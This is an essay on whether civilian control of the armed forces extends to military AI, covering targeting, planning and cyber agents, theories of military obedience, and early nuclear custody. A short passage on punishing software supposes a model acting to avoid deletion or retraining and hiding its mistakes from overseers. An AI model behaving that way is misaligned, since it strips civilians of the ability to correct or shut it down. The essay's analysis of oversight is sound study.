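# Would civilian control of the military extend to advanced military AI?

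## What is civilian control, and what would it have to cover in military AI?

Civilian control of the military is the rule that elected civilians and the people they appoint, not officers, decide military policy and can find out whether the armed forces carry it out. Voters choose a government, the government directs the armed forces, and the armed forces use violence on the voters' behalf. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to rank targets and plan operations, and they are preparing to use it for more tasks. Civilian control would have to cover these systems too for civilians to keep deciding military policy and checking whether it is carried out.

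Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, describes the basic difficulty of civilian control as needing armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) describes a range of possible failures, from the military collapsing on the battlefield to it overthrowing the government. In between, the military might drain the treasury, pull the country into unwanted wars, or resist civilian direction.

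Preventing a coup is therefore only one of two problems. The other is governing the military from day to day, which means deciding what it buys, whom it may attack and under what rules, and then finding out whether it complied. *Agency Theory*, a paper on civil-military relations in Africa, observes that young democracies worry most about coups, while older ones struggle with daily control. Daily control is the main subject here.

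A country can be free of coups and still worry about military influence, as the United States shows. In a 2021 article, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn find no successful coup and no serious attempt in the country's history. Yet almost every secretary of defense since the first, James Forrestal, arrived worried that the military had gained too much influence under his predecessor. Officers can get what they want without disobeying an order. Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, mentions framing the alternatives, tailoring advice, leaking to the press, and carrying out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose.

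Scholars differ on how to tell whether civilians control the military. In *Civilian Control of the Military*, Michael Desch (1999) looks at the issues on which civilian and military preferences diverged and counts control as firm if civilians prevailed most of the time. Risa Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, notes that democratic militaries rarely disobey openly, so obedience is weak evidence of control. Brooks treats control as a continuing process in which elected leaders, their staffs and civil servants scrutinise plans and operations, and thinks very few democracies have fully developed such a process. In India, one of Brooks's examples, civil servants are firmly in charge of the armed forces but often discount what officers tell them, and procurement, planning and operations have suffered.

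For AI, Brooks's account is more useful than Desch's. Desch's measure relies on disputes, which arise only when civilians know there is something to disagree about. Desch worried that counting disputes might exaggerate the amount of conflict. With software on classified networks, the count could instead understate it, because ministers can't dispute a system they have never heard of.

The case for civilian control is that voters can remove a politician who makes a bad decision but cannot remove a general. It holds even when the general has better judgment. In Feaver's phrase, civilians "have the right to be wrong." Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls this the principal norm for democracies and accepts that it strains military professionalism. The same reasoning would leave the decision to go to war with ministers even if a planning model could assess wars more accurately than any of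 them.

### The civilians who share control

Several civilian institutions share control of the military. War on the Rocks' *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter from eight former US secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes how this works in the United States. Orders for operations run from the president to the civilian secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, the officers who lead forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. Congress has the power to declare war, and it authorises and appropriates military funding. The Senate votes on senior civilian appointments and on the promotion of officers to the rank of major and above, and congressional committees can compel officers and officials to testify. Courts can rule a policy or an order unlawful, which is decisive in practice because the military must refuse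 unlawful orders.

The letter leaves out auditors, who check where the money went and whether a programme delivered what it promised. The African Security Sector Network's *What is Security Sector Reform?* lists financial audit units, ministries and legislative committees among the bodies that oversee security forces. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office does this auditing for Congress, and inspectors general do it inside the departments.

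In parliamentary democracies, by contrast, the prime minister and defence minister answer to the legislature. DCAF's *Parliaments*, a guide from a Geneva centre on the governance of security forces, gives legislators the job of shaping the law under which the forces operate and making sure that both the forces and the executive follow it.

Desch argues that an assertive legislature, though constitutionally proper, tends to weaken civilian control by diluting executive authority. Blankshain cites Deborah Avant's comparison of Britain and the United States, which found that divisions among civilians made the military less responsive to pressure to adapt. The Strategy Bridge's *We Want It, What Is It?* defends divided control on the grounds that civilian governments can be tyrannical too. The framers of the US Constitution split control between the executive and the legislature because they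 cared which civilians held it.

The disagreement matters for AI because one civilian official may know a system well while the others have never heard of it. If a defence secretary directs a secret AI programme without Congress's knowledge, the programme is under civilian control by a definition that counts only the executive. It is only partly so under the American constitutional design, which divides control between the executive and Congress.

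### Feaver's goals as a test

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) divides what civilians want from the military into six parts, which *Agency Theory* reproduces. Three are functional, concerning whether the military does its job, and three are relational, concerning who is in charge. Each of the six can easily be turned into a question about AI.

| | What civilians want to know about the military | The same question about military AI |
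|---|---|---|
| Functional | Is it doing what civilians asked, in the way they asked? | Does the system pursue the goal civilians set, within the limits they set? |
| Functional | Is it working to the fullest extent of its duty? | Do the system and its operators complete the whole task, including slow parts such as checking for bystanders? |
| Functional | Is it competent? | Has anyone shown that the system works under realistic conditions? |
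| Relational | Do civilians make the key decisions in substance as well as in name? | Did a civilian understand and choose this use of the system, or merely sign for it? |
| Relational | Do civilians choose which decisions to leave to the military? | Did civilians choose which decisions to leave to software? |
| Relational | Does the military avoid conduct that would erode civilian supremacy over time? | Could a later government still change the system or withdraw it? |

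Civilian control includes being able to find out the answer in every row, so an answer counts only if civilians can get it without relying solely on the people or software they supervise.

The relational questions are easier to neglect because a force can do excellent work while failing them. *Agency Theory* compares the civilian to a car owner who must rely on a mechanic's diagnosis, even though the mechanic gains from an expensive repair. Officers likewise have reasons to overstate a threat, or the cost of a mission they would rather avoid. A planning model has no career incentive to do this, but if it supplies the only three options a minister sees, it has already narrowed the decision, even if no one intended to slant the advice.

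Delegation is just as easy to miss. Feaver and Kohn point out that no fixed boundary separates civilian from military matters. Civilians draw the line, and they may move it when technology changes. With AI, the line can move without anyone treating the change as a decision. Suppose targeting software shows an analyst only matches above a certain confidence level, and an engineer picks that level. The engineer has then determined how many doubtful cases any human will see.

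### The kinds of military AI at issue

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, sorts military AI by how directly a system takes part in killing and how much of the decision people hand to it. The least automated systems offer options that a person accepts or rejects, while the most automated act without anyone's approval at the time.

Target recognition usually involves relatively little automation, though it is close to the use of force. The US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) began Project Maven in 2017 so that software could pick out objects such as vehicles and people in drone video. Such software is a decision-support system, which makes recommendations that a person approves or rejects. Its use has since spread well beyond video. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon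 Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and AI tools helped them to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages. No defence secretary can examine that many targets one at a time, so civilians have to control such a campaign by setting rules beforehand and reviewing records afterwards.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A long-standing example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an air-defence radar and then dives into it. Unarmed systems can also be autonomous. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American vessel that tracks submarines under sparse remote supervision and recently moved from prototype to fleet control.

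Cyber agents are language models equipped with tools, memory and a planning loop to attack or defend computer networks. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, cites tests by the nonprofit METR in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) equivalent to a day's work by a well-paid expert. The same model failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Feaver's question about competence therefore has no single answer for such a system, and civilians must ask it for each mission.

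Planning models propose courses of action to commanders. The US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, and *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) treats its effect on officers' thinking as unexplored. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January includes a project called Agent Network to develop agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) likewise places military AI on a spectrum of rising autonomy that begins with tools for analysing data.

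*Beyond Killer Robots* expected the public to object most to machines that kill without human approval. Civilian control has to cover more than those machines, because a planning model that kills nobody may still influence whether a government chooses to fight. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Nichols notes, excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so most cyber agents and planning models fall outside it.

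### Why human control is not the same as civilian control

Public debate about military AI is usually about human control, the ability of some person to understand, direct and stop the machine. For example, *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, asks how humans will keep control of warfare fought at machine speed. Civilian control also concerns which people hold that control.

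The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A sergeant with a monitoring screen and an off switch could meet that definition without any civilian involvement. The memorandum separately defines the "chain of command" as the succession of designated individuals through whom authority, direction and control pass. The American chain of command leads up to a civilian secretary and an elected president, but it does not include Congress. When the memorandum names the recipients of a report, they are officials around the president.

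Human control and civilian control can each exist without the other. A commander might test a weapon thoroughly, watch it throughout its mission and be able to recall it at any moment, while no civilian knows that it exists. Human control would be complete, but the answer to every relational question in Feaver's list would be no, because civilians would have decided nothing.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, is a partial example. It was not AI in the modern sense, though it could act inside the plant without an operator. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, maintain that no congressional committee was briefed before its use, and that disclosure came years later through journalism. Press accounts do describe presidential approval, so the gap was in legislative oversight. Malik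 and colleagues also assert that no legislature anywhere has reviewed an autonomous cyber weapon before it acted. Public evidence cannot establish this, since a secret briefing may leave no public trace.

In the reverse case, a minister studies a proposal, obtains legal advice, informs the parliamentary committee and authorises a system that no operator can stop after launch. Civilians made the decision and knew what they were delegating, but if the system strays from its task, neither they nor the officers below them can regain control of it. NotPetya, a self-spreading program that the US Justice Department attributed to Russian military intelligence, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries in 2017. Who approved its spread beyond Ukraine is undocumented, and democratic oversight in Russia is weak, so the case illustrates only the loss of control after release.

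Having a person operate a military AI system may not be enough to ensure human control, let alone civilian control. *Beyond Killer Robots* warns that time pressure and complexity can make oversight more formal than meaningful. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) adds that an officer can approve every step even though a commercial supplier has fixed the options, the defaults and what the system will refuse to do. The minister above that officer may know even less about where the options came from.

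Nichols proposes placing AI agents under a named commander who is accountable for the risk, because an agent can receive a task but nobody can punish it for failing. The proposal draws on modest experience with a group of agents that Nichols runs at home to find cheap computer hardware. Each unit would preserve its model versions, its mission orders, the tasks its agents issued and every human intervention, and the pilot units would document their work for Congress. A commander needs the unit's records to work out why an agent failed. An auditor or a legislative committee could also use them to reconstruct who decided what, provided the law lets them see the records.

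## Why do soldiers obey civilians, and would those reasons hold for machines?

Fear of punishment is one explanation for why soldiers, who have the weapons, obey politicians, who have none. An officer who defies the government can lose a career, but Nichols observes that nobody can punish an AI agent for failing. Other explanations credit the pride officers take in their profession, or the values they share with civilians. Some theorists instead try to explain when civilians get their way, and point to how hard civilians question their generals or how dangerous the outside world seems.

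All these theories are about human beings. Blankshain describes democratic control as a chain of delegation from the public to the government to the military, and officers who delegate part of their work to software add a link to that chain. The software may lack whatever makes soldiers obey. Officers who rely on it may also have less reason to obey, or a better excuse for disobeying.

### Huntington and the professional officer

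The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the most influential answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He proposed a bargain he called objective control. Civilians set policy goals and decide when to use force, then leave officers alone to plan and run operations. In return, officers stay out of politics and serve any legitimate government. Huntington thought officers whose autonomy was secure would become experts in the "management of violence" and lose interest in politics, making the army both obedient and good at fighting. Under the alternative, subjective control, civilians reduce the military's autonomy and draw it into their own politics and values. He expected such armies to fight badly.

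This theory still influences American officers from their time as junior lieutenants, according to a former commandant of the Army War College quoted in Risa Brooks's 2020 article *Paradoxes of Professionalism*. Brooks argues that the bargain protects civilians' authority to give orders but weakens their control over what the military does. Officers who regard operations as theirs to run come to see civilian supervision as interference. Huntington encouraged this view by writing that professional standards could justify disobeying a statesman's order if the order was militarily absurd and had no political implications.

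Surveys that Brooks cites suggest a professional ethic does not produce obedience by itself. In the late 1990s, 28 per cent of veterans who had served at high levels thought resignation an appropriate response to an "unwise" order. By 2013 the figure was 63 per cent, and 23 per cent thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order even at the risk of a court martial. A retired officer risks nothing by giving these answers, so the figures probably overstate how many would resign or resist while serving.

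A more basic complaint is that the theory is circular. Huntington defined a professional officer corps partly by its readiness to obey civilians, so its professionalism cannot explain why it obeys. *Agency Theory* offers a partial defence: if officers obey in exchange for autonomy, the theory describes an incentive and is not circular. The historical objections are harder to answer. Huntington warned that the United States could not sustain the Cold War unless its society became more conservative, closer in outlook to its officers. Instead the country extended civil rights and social welfare, and it still prevailed. The Ashbrook Center (2007) adds that Huntington was wrong about how isolated the army had been in the late nineteenth century, and that the line between civilian and military matters is less clear than his admirers suppose.

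Software cannot be a party to Huntington's bargain, because it gains nothing from being left alone. The bargain could still hold between civilians and officers, but it would probably leave AI to the officers, which is a problem. In a targeting model, for example, the setting that determines which doubtful matches an analyst sees also affects how many bystanders die. But tuning the model looks like a technical matter that a minister should leave to professionals, so Huntington's division of labour gives the minister no reason to ask about it.

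AI also threatens the expertise that the military profession depends on. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published in War on the Rocks, Risa Brooks expects the military to rely more on commercial technology firms, which would leave officers with less exclusive knowledge. Some officers may resist politically. Brooks cites General Matthew Ridgway, who campaigned in the 1950s against President Eisenhower's strategy of massive nuclear retaliation because he feared it would end the army's special claim to the conduct of war.

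She also imagines the commander of a carrier strike group telling an AI system simply to "protect the carrier". Today, several layers of subordinate commanders would turn that order into action. They apply the profession's standards to particular cases and might question an order that seemed mistaken or unlawful. If the order bypasses them, the remaining officers may hold to the professional ethic as strongly as ever, but it will influence far fewer decisions.

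### Janowitz and shared values

The sociologist Morris Janowitz, in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), doubted that anyone could keep the two spheres apart. War and peace were becoming harder to distinguish, and he thought armies were turning into constabulary forces, which stay constantly ready, use as little force as they can and aim for stable international relations more than victory. An officer in such a force makes political judgments all the time, so Janowitz wanted officers to understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they served. Rosa Brooks, a law professor who has worked in the Pentagon (and is not the Risa Brooks quoted above), writes in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025) that Janowitz feared a military that grew too isolated might pursue institutional interests at odds with the country's needs.

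Feaver objects, and *Agency Theory* agrees, that shared values do not explain how civilians direct the military day to day. An officer can share a minister's values and still disagree about how many troops a mission needs. It also matters which values officers absorb. In Heidi Urben's 2009 survey of more than 4,000 serving US Army officers, a quarter thought it appropriate for serving personnel to criticise elected officials in public, and a third wanted no limits on public political expression. Risa Brooks treats the results as a failure of Huntington's norms, but they are a problem for Janowitz too. He also wanted officers to avoid party politics, and officers who live close to a divided society may pick up its divisions.

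Training a language model resembles both accounts up to a point. Developers first train the model to predict text from a vast body of mostly civilian writing, which is a little like Janowitz's immersion in society. They then adjust it with examples, ratings and written principles until it tends to follow instructions and decline certain requests. This stage is a little like a military academy, which teaches law, doctrine and habits of deference. A trained system might do better than a graduate in some respects, because it does not get tired or frightened and has no friends to avenge. If it reliably kept to the rules of engagement under fire, it would do much of what Huntington hoped professional officers would do.

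Military training and AI training are less alike in who does the teaching. The state owns its military academies, and a legislature can inspect their syllabuses. But a company usually trains the model, for many kinds of customers, and the model may reach the military with the company's choices about its conduct already built in.

Civilians also have much less evidence that training has worked for a model than for an officer. By the time an officer commands a large force, superiors have watched them for twenty years or more, in many postings and under different kinds of pressure. A model may enter service months after its training ends, and its replacement may behave differently. Good conduct in tests is evidence, but a model may behave well in situations like those in its training and badly in others.

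Other people also help officers keep their values. Colleagues notice a lapse, promotion boards remember it, and an officer whose values have drifted can feel ashamed. A model has no such peers, and its copies will tend to make the same misjudgment wherever the military has installed them. A hundred officers facing a hard case will usually disagree, which may alert someone higher up. However, retraining can change every copy of a model within weeks, while reforming the outlook of an officer corps takes a generation. That speed would benefit whoever controlled the retraining, whether elected civilians or someone else.

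Civilians would find it harder to predict how a machine would interpret an ambiguous order than how officers would. *Principled Agents*, a 2017 article on the American armed services, argues that each service interprets unclear policy through its own culture. An experienced defence secretary can learn those habits and word orders to the navy or the army accordingly. A planning model must also fill the gaps in an order, but it does so according to patterns from its training, which politicians have not had decades to get used to.

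### Feaver's calculation

Relying on professional pride or shared values requires civilians to take a good deal on trust. Feaver argues instead that military obedience is never automatic and depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. He borrows the idea of a principal, who gives a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Feaver calls it working when the agent does what the principal wants, and shirking when the agent does anything else, even with great effort. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, counts foot-dragging and hostile leaks as shirking, along with open disobedience.

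According to *Agency Theory*, Feaver assumes that officers want to behave honourably, but also want particular policies and as much autonomy as they can get. They dislike missions that needlessly risk their lives, and they prefer to go into battle with overwhelming superiority. Honour restrains them from shirking, but it competes with these other wishes.

In Feaver's model, civilians first choose how closely to monitor the military, knowing that close monitoring takes money, time and political effort. Officers then decide whether to work or shirk. Unlike most economic theories of this type, the model doesn't assume that a principal who detects shirking will punish it, because a weak government may not dare to punish a popular general.

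A stripped-down version of the calculation fits on one line. An officer obeys when:

chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × size of the penalty > gain from shirking

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The penalty and the gain are in the same arbitrary units.

| Situation | Detection | Punishment | Penalty | Expected penalty | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
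| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 3.0 | 2 | Obeys |
| Civilians see less | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10 | 1.2 | 2 | Shirks |
| Civilians hesitate to punish | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | Shirks |
| Officer disagrees more strongly | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 3.0 | 4 | Shirks |

In the starting case, the officer expects to lose 3 by shirking and gain only 2, so obeying is the better choice. If the chance of detection falls to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 1.2 and shirking becomes the better choice, though the officer's character is the same in every row. The two choices are equally good when the chance of detection is one third, since 2 ÷ (0.6 × 10) ≈ 0.33.

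Civilians must also decide how closely to monitor officers. Suppose they would lose 5 units of utility if an officer shirked, and 3 by monitoring closely enough to raise the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.5. They should monitor more closely, because the officer would then obey. If the extra monitoring took 6 units instead, they would do better to tolerate the shirking. Feaver's model can therefore explain why a government might knowingly accept some disobedience.

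The best-known evidence is President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur from command in the Korean War in April 1951, after MacArthur had publicly challenged the government's policy of keeping the war limited. Truman dismissed him even though MacArthur was a national hero and Truman himself was unpopular. Owens, summarising Feaver, says a generation of officers learned from the episode to expect punishment if they shirked. They obeyed through most of the Cold War, although they often disagreed sharply with civilians.

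By the 1990s, several factors in Feaver's model had changed. Civilian and military preferences diverged further after the Cold War, so the military had more to gain from shirking. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a post held by Colin Powell, who was popular and politically skilled. President Clinton had an uneasy relationship with the military and seemed unlikely to punish anyone. The model predicts more shirking under these conditions, even if civilians monitor closely, and Feaver argues that shirking did increase.

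The account fits both periods better than Huntington's does, but it is hard to test. Nobody can measure what officers in 1955 expected to happen if they disobeyed, and decades of obedience after one dismissal could have other causes. People also disagree about how closely civilians monitored the military. Owens reports that this monitoring was intrusive in the 1990s, but later complains that there was "practically no civilian oversight" in the Clinton years.

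The theory also depends on a little of the professionalism it was meant to replace. According to *Agency Theory*, Feaver concedes that civilians can punish officers only if officers are willing to accept punishment, so he doubts that his model fits coup-prone countries. The paper argues that outsiders can sometimes punish officers instead, as when the African Union shut Mauritania out after its 2005 coup, but acknowledges that this did not reverse the coup.

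Since January 2025, President Trump has removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, among many others. Rosa Brooks concludes that an officer who displeases the president can now expect a quick end to even the most distinguished career. In the formula, this higher chance of punishment makes obedience more likely. But the formula doesn't distinguish an officer who shirked from one who gave honest but unwelcome advice. If officers expect to suffer for bringing bad news, they have a reason to keep quiet about a failing AI system, and civilians will then detect fewer problems.

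### Who pays when software goes wrong?

It is unclear what would count as punishing software. A government can delete a model or withdraw it from service, but this deters the model only if it acts to avoid being deleted or withdrawn. Otherwise, civilians could detect every fault and still not deter it. Monitoring would still be useful because it helps people find what to repair.

In training, engineers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that low-scoring outputs become rarer. They sometimes call this reward and punishment, but it is closer to re-educating an officer than to threatening one. A model that acted to avoid deletion or retraining could be deterred in Feaver's sense, but civilians should not want such a model, because it would have a reason to hide its mistakes from them. They need a system that does not interfere when people correct it or shut it down, which would be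 the counterpart to an officer's willingness to accept punishment. Designers have to build in this behavior and test for it.

Software can nonetheless shirk under Feaver's definition. A cyber agent that energetically attacks the wrong network is departing from what civilians want. Because the agent has nothing to gain and faces no penalty, the inequality cannot be used to predict what it will do. Any prediction has to draw on its design, its training and the situation it meets.

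The penalty has to fall on people instead, perhaps the commander who used the system, the official who approved it or the company that supplied it. *Agency Theory* lists the punishments that Feaver thinks civilians can use: more intrusive monitoring, budget cuts, forced retirement (sometimes at a lower rank, which reduces the pension), military justice, and informal sanctions such as a public rebuke. All of these can reach a commander, and some can reach an official. A supplier can instead face penalties such as a cancelled contract or a lawsuit, and military law seldom covers its engineers. Rosa Brooks argues more generally that AI and other new means of coercion lie partly outside the armed forces, so theories of soldiers' obedience explain less than they used to.

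Sharing the blame among several parties can weaken deterrence for each of them. Suppose a commander would gain 2 by skipping a slow check on a targeting system's output. As in the starting case, the resulting mistake has a 0.5 chance of coming to light, the chance of punishment is 0.6 and the penalty is 10, so the expected penalty is 3. But investigators must now also decide whether the fault lay with the commander, the model, its data or the official who approved it. If there is only a 0.4 chance that they blame the commander, the expected penalty drops to 1.2, which is less than the gain. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show that confusion about responsibility can weaken deterrence as much as a fall in the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2. A rule that made the commander responsible in advance would restore the expected penalty to 3.

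AI can also both raise and lower the chance of detection. *Agency Theory* describes several ways civilians can keep watch on a military agent, including limiting what they delegate and taking authority back. Both should be easier with software than with officers. An engineer can confine a system to a certain area or a few hours, or cut off its network access, and the system will not resent the limits or complain about them to a senator.

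Civilians also try to promote officers who will not need much monitoring. With AI, they choose among suppliers and models, and every supplier, like an ambitious candidate, has a reason to make its product look better than it is. Civilians have to learn from testing what they would learn about a general from twenty years of personnel reports.

AI is more likely to weaken Feaver's "fire alarms". These are third parties, such as journalists, think tanks, rival services and conscripts, who watch the military for their own reasons and complain when something seems wrong. War on the Rocks describes forecasts that AI and robots will let smaller forces do work that now takes large deployments. Fewer people would then see what happened and be able to tell a reporter or a member of parliament about it.

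"Police patrols", meaning routine audits and required reports, could improve because a system can record each input and output in more detail than any officer would remember. But the record helps only if civilians can obtain and understand it. On balance, War on the Rocks predicts that civilian control will weaken. Officials will need technical training before they can challenge a claim that rests on AI, machine outputs are often hard to explain, and officers may use the technology as cover to get a policy they already favoured. This forecast depends on choices civilians still have to make about records and staff.

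### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Monitoring what the military does is of limited use if civilians cannot judge the advice it gives them beforehand. Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) studies how successful wartime leaders handled such advice. Lincoln and Churchill repeatedly questioned officers about the reasons for their advice, including on operations, and sometimes overruled them. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue," in which both sides speak frankly and the civilian has the final word. He attributes the American failure in Vietnam mainly to bad policy and strategy, whereas many officers blamed civilian meddling.

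Cohen's critics can point out that he chose leaders who won, and that a confident civilian can ask searching questions and still be wrong. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the estimate. That July Owens praised Rumsfeld for exercising civilian control, but warned that officers thought he wanted yes-men around him. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, judges that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz were badly wrong, whether or not Shinseki's figure was right.

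They could dismiss Shinseki's estimate because it was only an experienced officer's opinion. Echevarria asks what would have happened if it had been backed by AI analytics, by which he means software that finds patterns in large collections of historical and other data. He thinks such advice would be harder to overrule. Politicians would keep the last word in law, but many would defer, because a minister who rejected a respected model's forecast and then lost the war would be ruined. The military would then be supreme in practice, without any officer having disobeyed. He makes the same point about General Stanley McChrystal's 2009 request for more troops in Afghanistan, which put heavy pressure on President Obama even without a model behind it.

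Echevarria calls his essay speculative, and its weakest point is the comparison with sport. West Point's football team uses analytics to decide whether to gamble on its last attempt to keep the ball. Its success rate was 85.7 per cent in 2018 and 66.7 per cent in 2019. The team faces that decision many times a season, so it can test the analytics. Governments seldom decide whether to invade a country, and no two invasions are much alike. A war-planning model may therefore never have a record that justifies the deference Echevarria expects, though people may defer to it anyway.

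War on the Rocks considers the opposite reaction. When Google's AlphaGo program played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, one of its moves was so hard to explain that Lee left the room to think about it. Civilians may discount a military recommendation that is just as hard to explain. Whether they defer too much or too little, the dialogue has broken down because neither they nor the generals can question the model well. Churchill could ask a general why he recommended a plan, and the general had to produce an argument. If the general can only reply that the model ranked the plan highest, further questions won't help the minister.

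Civilians could buy a model of their own. Echevarria predicts an arms race in analytics, with each side citing its own forecasts and paying the most for the company with the best record. That company would then be an unelected third party to the conversation. A second model would still have some value, because if two systems built on different data recommend different wars, the minister at least knows that the recommendations are open to dispute.

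More hopefully, AI might let civilians examine military options more closely than they can today. Risa Brooks reports that General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2015 that officers learn to start with a clear objective, prepare high-, medium- and low-risk options, and pick the middle one. Elected officials want to know what the military could do before they settle on an objective. Staff officers find this exasperating, partly because each new option means days of work. A planning model could produce rough options in minutes, and a minister could see how they changed with fewer troops, a longer war or an ally that stayed out. This would help only if civilians or their own staff were allowed to question the model and change its assumptions. If they saw only the finished recommendation, they would be no better placed than Obama was in 2009.

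### Desch and the pressure of rivals

Obedience may also have causes that neither generals nor ministers control. Desch argued in 1999 that civilian control varies with the threats a country faces. A serious external threat unites civilians and keeps the military's attention on the enemy. When that threat fades, civilians and the military are freer to quarrel, and control weakens. Threats from inside the country, such as an insurgency, tend to draw the military into politics.

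Desch's explanation competes with Feaver's because both fit American history after 1945. Officers mostly obeyed during the Cold War and were more difficult in the 1990s. Feaver attributes the change largely to weaker expectations of punishment, and Desch to the disappearance of the Soviet Union. MacArthur's defiance is hard for Desch to explain because it came while American troops were fighting Chinese troops. One case does not refute a theory about general tendencies, but it suggests that a foreign threat is not enough to make a commander obey.

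If governments regard a rival's progress in military AI as a serious threat, Desch's theory predicts good relations between ministers and generals. Both would want the new systems quickly, so they would have few disputes, and Desch's method of counting who wins disputes would show firm civilian control. Yet the same urgency could lead civilians to approve systems they had barely examined. War on the Rocks predicts pressure to let machines make more decisions as adversaries do so, and notes that commanders may accept risks that worry civilians. In a race, civilians may come to accept those risks too.

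Much of what ministers know about a rival's AI comes from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and companies with systems to sell, all of which may benefit from an alarming estimate. After a war, legislatures usually demand an account of what happened, but a race in AI has no obvious end, so there may never be a point at which anyone feels free to ask for one. An external threat can also make people more cooperative, but it does not make a model more reliable.

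### The case for relying on commanders

Some writers think this problem is less new than it looks, because existing command responsibility already extends to AI. They argue that a commander who deploys a system is responsible for what it does, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a grounding that happened while the captain was asleep. A complicated autopilot would not excuse the captain. On this view, civilians need only keep holding commanders to account.

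*Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, argues in detail for autonomous weapons. Air defence units already work under one of three orders, called weapons control statuses. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" lets them engage targets they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" lets them engage anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The commander chooses the status to suit the threat and the surroundings, and no one has to approve each shot.

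The article would apply the same statuses to machines. During a declared conflict in the Taiwan Strait, where the targets would be large warships and there would be little civilian shipping, it would allow an autonomous system to operate under weapons tight or even weapons free. In central Tehran, the same system would be on weapons hold, and a human would authorise each engagement. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, already takes a similar approach. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended.

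Commanders already make such choices for human crews, and a wrong status kills civilians then too, so anyone who objects that commanders cannot be trusted with these choices has to explain why they can be trusted with them now. This is a good reply to people who treat autonomous weapons as entirely new. The proposal would also fix the weak point in the formula, because a weapons control status is, in the article's words, "a decision with a name and an owner". Investigators would not have to divide blame among a commander, an official and a supplier.

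But a commander may find it harder to predict what a machine will do than what a crew will do. An officer who orders weapons tight knows roughly what the crew will count as positive identification because they have had much the same training, and a crew member who is unsure can ask. With an autonomous system, an engineer may have decided what counts as identification years earlier, and the commander has to rely on test results. Punishing the commander for errors that no one in that position could have foreseen would be unfair, and it would deter little except perhaps the use of the system.

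Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, commanders are liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so when it kills the wrong people, there may be no subordinate's crime for which to hold the commander liable. A commander who used the machine recklessly could still be directly liable, as with any other weapon. A superior can also dismiss an officer without proving a crime, as Truman did with MacArthur.

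Accountability for commanders is also only one part of civilian control. A commander answers through other officers to a civilian minister. This works only as well as the minister's chances of learning about a failure and being willing to act on it, the same two probabilities that Feaver's theory began with. Holding a commander accountable does not show whether civilians chose the policy. The American Mind proposes that the military set out in formal doctrine which weapons control statuses a commander may use in which surroundings, rather than let procurement decisions settle the question. Ministers and legislators could read, debate and change such a doctrine. It would give them no control over a planning model, because such a model never fires at anything and no commander sets it to weapons hold.

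## How did civilians keep control of nuclear weapons, and where did it slip?

Before AI, nuclear weapons were the hardest test of whether American civilians could control a new military technology. Besides relying on officers' professionalism and the threat of punishment, civilians at first kept the weapons in their own custody and later fitted many of them with coded locks. Throughout, they reserved the basic decision to use the weapons for the president. No one is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authorization. But presidents gave up much of this control during the 1950s, partly in secret, and later presidents were sometimes surprised to learn what the armed forces could do without their approval.

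### Civilian custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred nuclear weapons from the army, which had built them, to an Atomic Energy Commission run by five civilians. The commission could hand weapons over to the military only if the president told it to. The act also required the commission to keep a new joint committee of the House and Senate "fully and currently informed", which gave Congress a legal right to know about a highly secret programme.

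Civilian custody was practical because the early bombs had removable nuclear cores. The air force could train with the casings while the commission held the cores. An officer who seized a casing would have had only a large conventional explosive.

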